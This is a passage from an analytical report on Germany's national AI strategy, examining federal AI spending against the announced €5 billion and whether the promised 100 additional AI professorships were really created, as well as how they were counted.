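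The first point is fair, because federal countries divide their budgets differently. But the ministry did not estimate what the Länder or German companies were spending, so nobody could make the comparison it asked for. Adding private money might well make Germany look worse. In a later question to the government, the AfD cited Stanford University's AI Index, which put private investment in AI in 2022 at $47.3 billion in the United States, $13.4 billion in China and $2.3 billion in Germany. These figures may leave out much of what manufacturers spend on AI inside their own plants, which was the spending the ministry had in mind, but the omission would have to be very large to close the twenty-to-one gap between the United States and Germany.

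The ministry did not say which comparison it meant, so its remark about the defence budget is ambiguous. If the critics had counted only civilian programmes, adding military money would widen the gap, but if they had counted both, the ministry could reasonably object that weapons research is a poor benchmark for a civilian strategy.

Bitkom's comparison a year later was weaker than the Greens' because Rohleder compared the German funds with a $100 billion programme that was only under discussion in the United States. His question whether the strategy was the right size was still reasonable, and others kept asking it. In September 2023 a group of professors whom the Humboldt Foundation had helped bring to Germany called for more investment, and one of them told the newspaper *Die Welt* that it had to increase tenfold. The professors had an obvious interest in larger research budgets. The government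 replied that their recommendations largely matched measures it had already started, and did not endorse the tenfold increase.

### The increase to €5 billion and what the ministries spent

In June 2020 the coalition added €2 billion for AI as part of its pandemic stimulus package, which raised the planned total to €5 billion by 2025. The German Federal Government (2020) dated the decision to June in its December update of the strategy, although people often credit the increase to the update itself. The extra money was mainly for supercomputers, opening up data that had been inaccessible, and linking the Centres of Excellence with companies in their regions.

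In March 2024 the opposition CDU/CSU asked how much of the €5 billion the ministries had spent. The government's answer, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Weiterentwicklung der KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung* (2024), covers only the additional money: three instalments of €500 million from the 2019, 2020 and 2021 budgets and the €2 billion from the stimulus package.

| Position in March 2024 | Amount |
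|---|---|
| Planned total by 2025 | €5 billion |
| Additional money provided so far | €3.5 billion |
| of which paid out | about €1.97 billion |
| of which committed but not yet paid | over €1.04 billion |
| of which neither paid nor committed | just under €0.5 billion |

The three instalments total €1.5 billion, so half of the original €3 billion had arrived as additional money five years after the announcement. The other half presumably had to come from the ministries' regular programmes, which this count excludes. If the lead ministries' own budget lines had stayed at their 2019 level, they would have supplied roughly €650 million over the seven years to 2025. The rest of that half would have had to come from growth in those lines or from other ministries.

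With less than two years to go, the ministries had paid out 56 per cent of the additional money. The KI Bundesverband had complained the previous summer that they had spent only €1.28 billion on the strategy by May 2023, and that the draft budget for 2024 contained clear cuts. If the association and the government were counting the same thing, the ministries paid out nearly €700 million more in the next ten months. One would expect payments under commitment authorisations to start slowly and then speed up, because grants approved in one year run for several more.

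A broader count looks better for the government. In February 2024 the government answered that all federal investment in AI in 2022 and 2023 came to €1.54 billion, of which it could clearly assign €730 million to research funding, €209 million to start-ups and smaller companies, and €182 million to infrastructure. That is about €770 million a year, twice the average implied by the 2018 figure, but only 0.19 per cent of the federal budget in 2023. The ministries had committed another €836 million to AI projects for 2024. One cannot add these amounts to the €1.97 billion because the two counts overlap. But they total almost €2.4 billion for three years alone, so federal spending on AI very probably passed the original €3 billion by the end of 2025, though it is uncertain whether it reached €5 billion.

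There appears to be no public final account for 2018 to 2025, and one would now be hard to draw up. In late 2025, the Greens asked the new government about federal support for AI in research. It replied in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Strategien und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Nutzung künstlicher Intelligenz in Forschung* (2025) that so many disciplines now used AI that the government could not clearly separate AI projects from others, or supply the requested figures for every AI project.

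## The 100 additional professorships

In the key points paper of July 2018, the government spoke of new AI chairs at selected locations, within the limits of the constitution. Four months later, it promised "at least 100 additional professorships" with a different aim, to establish AI broadly at German universities.

AfD deputies complained in spring 2019 that the strategy left open when the posts would be created, where they would be and how much funding they had. *Stand der Dinge bei der Schaffung von 100 zusätzlich neuen Professuren* (Bundesregierung, 2019) contains the complaint and the reply. The OECD later treated 2025 as the deadline in its report on AI in Germany, presumably because the strategy's funding ran until then. The government also did not define "additional", and most of the later dispute is about that word.

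### What the constitution allows

The Länder are responsible for universities, so they and the universities decide which chairs to set up and in which subjects. Under Article 91b(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the federal government can support research and teaching together with the Länder in matters of more than regional importance, if the two sides first reach an agreement. If the agreement mainly concerns universities, all 16 Länder generally have to consent. According to the Bundesregierung's *Verankerung von KI-Kompetenzen in der Hochschulbildung und Konsequenzen des Programmendes* (2025), a joint programme for AI in university teaching was based on this article.

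The research ministry therefore could not create an ordinary chair on its own. It could offer money, but a university had to want the chair and find someone to fill it. Because the government had not coordinated the strategy with the Länder, it still had to talk to them about the professorships after announcing the number.

### The three routes

The research ministry named three routes to the new professorships in the answer that the Deutscher Bundestag printed in February 2019. It wanted to recruit experts from abroad with the help of the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, expand teaching at the Centres of Excellence for AI, and set up a programme for professors that would be open to all universities.

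The Humboldt Foundation already had an award for leading researchers working abroad, and the ministry paid for a separate series of awards in AI. A university nominates a researcher, and the foundation awards up to €5 million to support the chair for a limited time. The Technical University of Munich used such an award to hire Stefanie Jegelka, who had moved to Berkeley after her doctorate in Tübingen and Zurich, according to Bavaria's state government. The ministry had planned 30 of these professorships by 2024, but universities filled 20, six of them with women. According to a December 2025 answer from the Deutscher Bundestag, the ministry had paid about €45 million for the awards up to that year and expected to pay another €40 million by 2031. The total of about €85 million comes to €4.25 million per professor.

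The second route took longer to arrange. The five university-based centres still depended on temporary project grants. *Bund und Länder stärken die Förderung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020), from the Joint Science Conference (GWK), reports that its federal and Länder ministers unanimously backed two new agreements on AI on 13 November 2020, about two years after the strategy. One put the centres on regular funding, with no end date, from 1 July 2022. The funding totals €100 million a year, split equally between the federal government and the host Land, according to a notice on the science news service idw. The universities appoint the professors.

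The ministry does not appear to have set up the third route, the open programme for professors. By November 2020 it was listing existing programmes instead, according to the Bundesregierung's *Zwischenbilanz bei der Berufung von 100 zusätzlichen KI-Professuren*. The most important was the Tenure-Track Programme, which the federal government and the Länder launched in 2016 to support 1,000 professorships in all subjects until 2032. Universities use it to appoint younger researchers, who receive a permanent chair if they pass an evaluation.

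The other agreement of 2020 created a new programme for AI across the university system. According to the Bundesregierung's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Hochschulbildung* (2024), the programme paid for measures such as degree courses and individual modules. The ministry does not name it among the sources of its professorships. The programme was due to end in December 2025 without a successor.

### Could Germany find 100 professors, and did it need them?

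In December 2018, the Greens asked how likely it was that Germany would find enough qualified people of international standing. The research ministry said it was "confident" that it could create the right conditions together with the Länder. Asked how it would make better salaries possible, it said only that this was a matter for its talks with the Länder. In May 2019, the ministry pointed to the size of the Humboldt award and the freedom it gives winners, but the award could help with at most 30 of the 100 posts.

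*KI-Forschung in Deutschland* (Huber, Huth and Alsabah 2020), a paper for Bitkom, explained why the other 70 would be harder to fill. According to Jan Peters of the Technical University of Darmstadt, 15 existing AI chairs were already vacant and difficult to fill at the end of 2018. Starting salaries for AI experts in the United States ranged from $300,000 to $500,000, and the large internet companies could also offer better laboratories and often more freedom in research. Even when everything went smoothly, at least a year passed between advertising a chair and the new professor's first day.

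By that standard, Bitkom itself was too optimistic when it called in 2019 for universities to fill 20 of the posts that year. In May, the government was still preparing its measures and reported no filled posts.

Huber and his co-authors also doubted that professorships were the right posts to fund. They described a German professor as a research manager who has little time for research after teaching, committees and grant applications, of which fewer than 30 per cent succeed. Doctoral students and other staff do most of the research. The Greens had made a similar point when they asked why the government, unlike the British one, had set no target for doctoral and postdoctoral posts. The ministry promised a programme for both groups in 2019. It has since funded three graduate schools, the Konrad Zuse Schools, which had supported 420 master's and doctoral students by December 2025.

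The criticism is stronger for research than for teaching. A university that wants to offer AI courses every year needs someone permanently responsible for teaching them, and the government had justified the 100 posts partly by the need to train experts. But if a new chair comes with only one assistant, the professor has to do most of that teaching alone. Huber and colleagues found that some existing chairs were in this position.

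### From none to 150

| Date | Announced or funded | Filled, by the government's count |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | At least 100 additional professorships | – |
| May 2019 | Measures in preparation, money not yet divided up | None reported |
| November 2019 | 30 Humboldt professorships for AI, due by 2024 | No figure |
| September 2020 | €4 million for the Humboldt professorships in that year's budget | 28, including 15 from the Tenure-Track Programme |
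| 2022 | Regular funding for the five centres from July | 100 |
| November 2023 | About €22 million forecast for Humboldt and tenure-track posts that year | 150 |
| December 2025 | About €40 million more for Humboldt awards by 2031 | 20 Humboldt professorships, no new overall total |

In August 2023 the research ministry presented an AI action plan that listed 150 additional professorships among its new features. The CDU/CSU, by then in opposition, assumed these were future posts and asked where and when they would be created. The ministry replied on 6 November, in the Bundesregierung's *Veröffentlichung, Umsetzung und Einordnung des Künstliche Intelligenz Aktionsplans* (2023), that universities had already created them with its support since the strategy. The 150 therefore include the original 100.

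The OECD broke the total down by programme:

| Source of the post | Professorships by 2023 |
|---|---|
| Tenure-Track Programme | 85 |
| Centres of Excellence for AI | 24 |
| Humboldt professorships for AI | 18 |
| Joint posts of universities and outside research institutes | 15 |
| Programmes of the German Research Foundation (DFG) | 8 |

More than half of the posts came from a programme that began two years before the strategy. The AfD had objected to this in autumn 2020, when the share was about the same. Its deputies wrongly argued that the government had ruled out tenure-track posts in May 2019. The government had said only that Humboldt professorships were not tenure-track posts and that it had not yet decided on other measures.

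Their better argument was that the programme was older than the strategy. The federal government replied that the strategy was a framework for current as well as future funding, and that leaving out successful older programmes would distort the picture. This is reasonable in a report on everything the government does for AI. It is less convincing for a promise of additional posts, because the 1,000 tenure-track professorships would have been created without the strategy. The strategy could at most persuade universities to use more of them for AI.

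The ministry spent about €0.71 million a year on each Humboldt professorship but only €0.12 million on each tenure-track post. From 2019 to 2023 it spent about €51 million on AI professors through the two programmes, including the forecast for 2023. The ministry could not give a figure for the other 47 posts, because the programmes that funded them also paid for other things.

In February 2024 the federal government put spending on AI professorships in 2022 and 2023 at €28 million, €10 million less than its earlier figures for the Humboldt and tenure-track posts alone. The earlier figure for 2023 was a forecast, but it would have to be almost twice the actual spending to explain the gap, so the two sets of figures probably cover different things. By either figure, the professorships, the strategy's best-known measure for universities, received less than 3 per cent of the AI investment the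 government reported for those two years.

### Counting the posts in Dresden and Leipzig

Additional professorships are hard to count, as the example of ScaDS.AI shows. TU Dresden and Leipzig University run this centre with ten research institutes. When it moved to regular funding in July 2022, TU Dresden (2022) announced up to twelve new AI professorships and one Humboldt professorship.

The "up to twelve" posts and the Humboldt professorship make at most 13, and the government counts only those that are filled. If ScaDS.AI had filled all twelve by 2023, it would have accounted for half of the 24 posts at the centres. The Humboldt professor would work at the centre but belong in another row of the OECD's breakdown, so checking the total for double counting would require a list of names.

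If the centre fills all 13 posts but hires three of the professors from AI chairs elsewhere in Germany, the government can rightly count 13 filled posts. The country, however, has gained only ten AI professors until the other universities find replacements. Huber and colleagues expected many such moves because established professors have a better chance of winning a new chair than younger researchers.

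They also described a case in Tübingen where even the post was not new. The Humboldt Foundation had settled an appointment under its ordinary programme before the government published the strategy, and the post then became one of the first two Humboldt professorships for AI.

Universities can also turn an existing chair in another subject into an AI chair, which adds an AI professor but takes one from the other subject. The government of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, a Land in the north-east, said that it was strengthening AI mainly in this way. Universities in Baden-Württemberg also rewrote the descriptions of existing posts, but the Land paid for ten additional junior professorships too, according to a press release from the research network Cyber Valley. Converted chairs are not necessarily included in the federal total, but the boundary is unclear because the 28 posts of 2020 included some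 that the Länder had set up "im Umfeld" (in the context) of federal measures.

The number of AI professorships also depends on how AI is defined. Huber and his co-authors found 201 AI professors at German universities in 2020. They counted only chairs with AI as their main focus and left out law, the social sciences and universities of applied sciences. The government counts professorships with a connection to AI. According to a press report that the AfD cited, the government's first 28 included a chair for civil law and technology law at the Humboldt University in Berlin. There are good reasons to fund such a chair, since the strategy also deals with regulation, but adding the government's 150 to the 201 would not give a meaningful total.

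### Was the target met?

| Reading of the promise | Posts by 2023 | Target met? |
|---|---|---|
| Filled posts related to AI, with federal support from any programme | 150 | Yes, in 2022 |
| The same, without the Tenure-Track Programme | 65 | No |
| Only the Humboldt and centre routes | 42 | No |
| Permanent posts only | Unknown | Open |
| Net gain in professors who work mainly on AI | Unknown | Open |

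The government uses the first reading, which its 2018 wording allows. On that reading, it kept the promise three years before the end of the funding period. But if "additional" means posts that would not exist without the strategy, the government very probably missed the target. Even the 65 posts outside the Tenure-Track Programme may include some that universities would have created anyway. The two Humboldt professorships filled after the 2023 count do not change this conclusion.

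The number of permanent posts among the 150 will become clear only over time. The centres have lasting funding, which the people the OECD consulted considered essential for hiring more professors. The tenure-track professors may still have to pass their evaluations. The Humboldt awards are meant to keep their winners in Germany permanently, but the universities will have to pay for the chairs when the award money runs out.

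The best way to test whether Germany has more AI professors than before would be to repeat the Bitkom survey with the same definition and see whether the number had passed 300. Even if it had, the federal government could not claim credit for the whole increase, because Bavaria had announced 100 AI professorships of its own.
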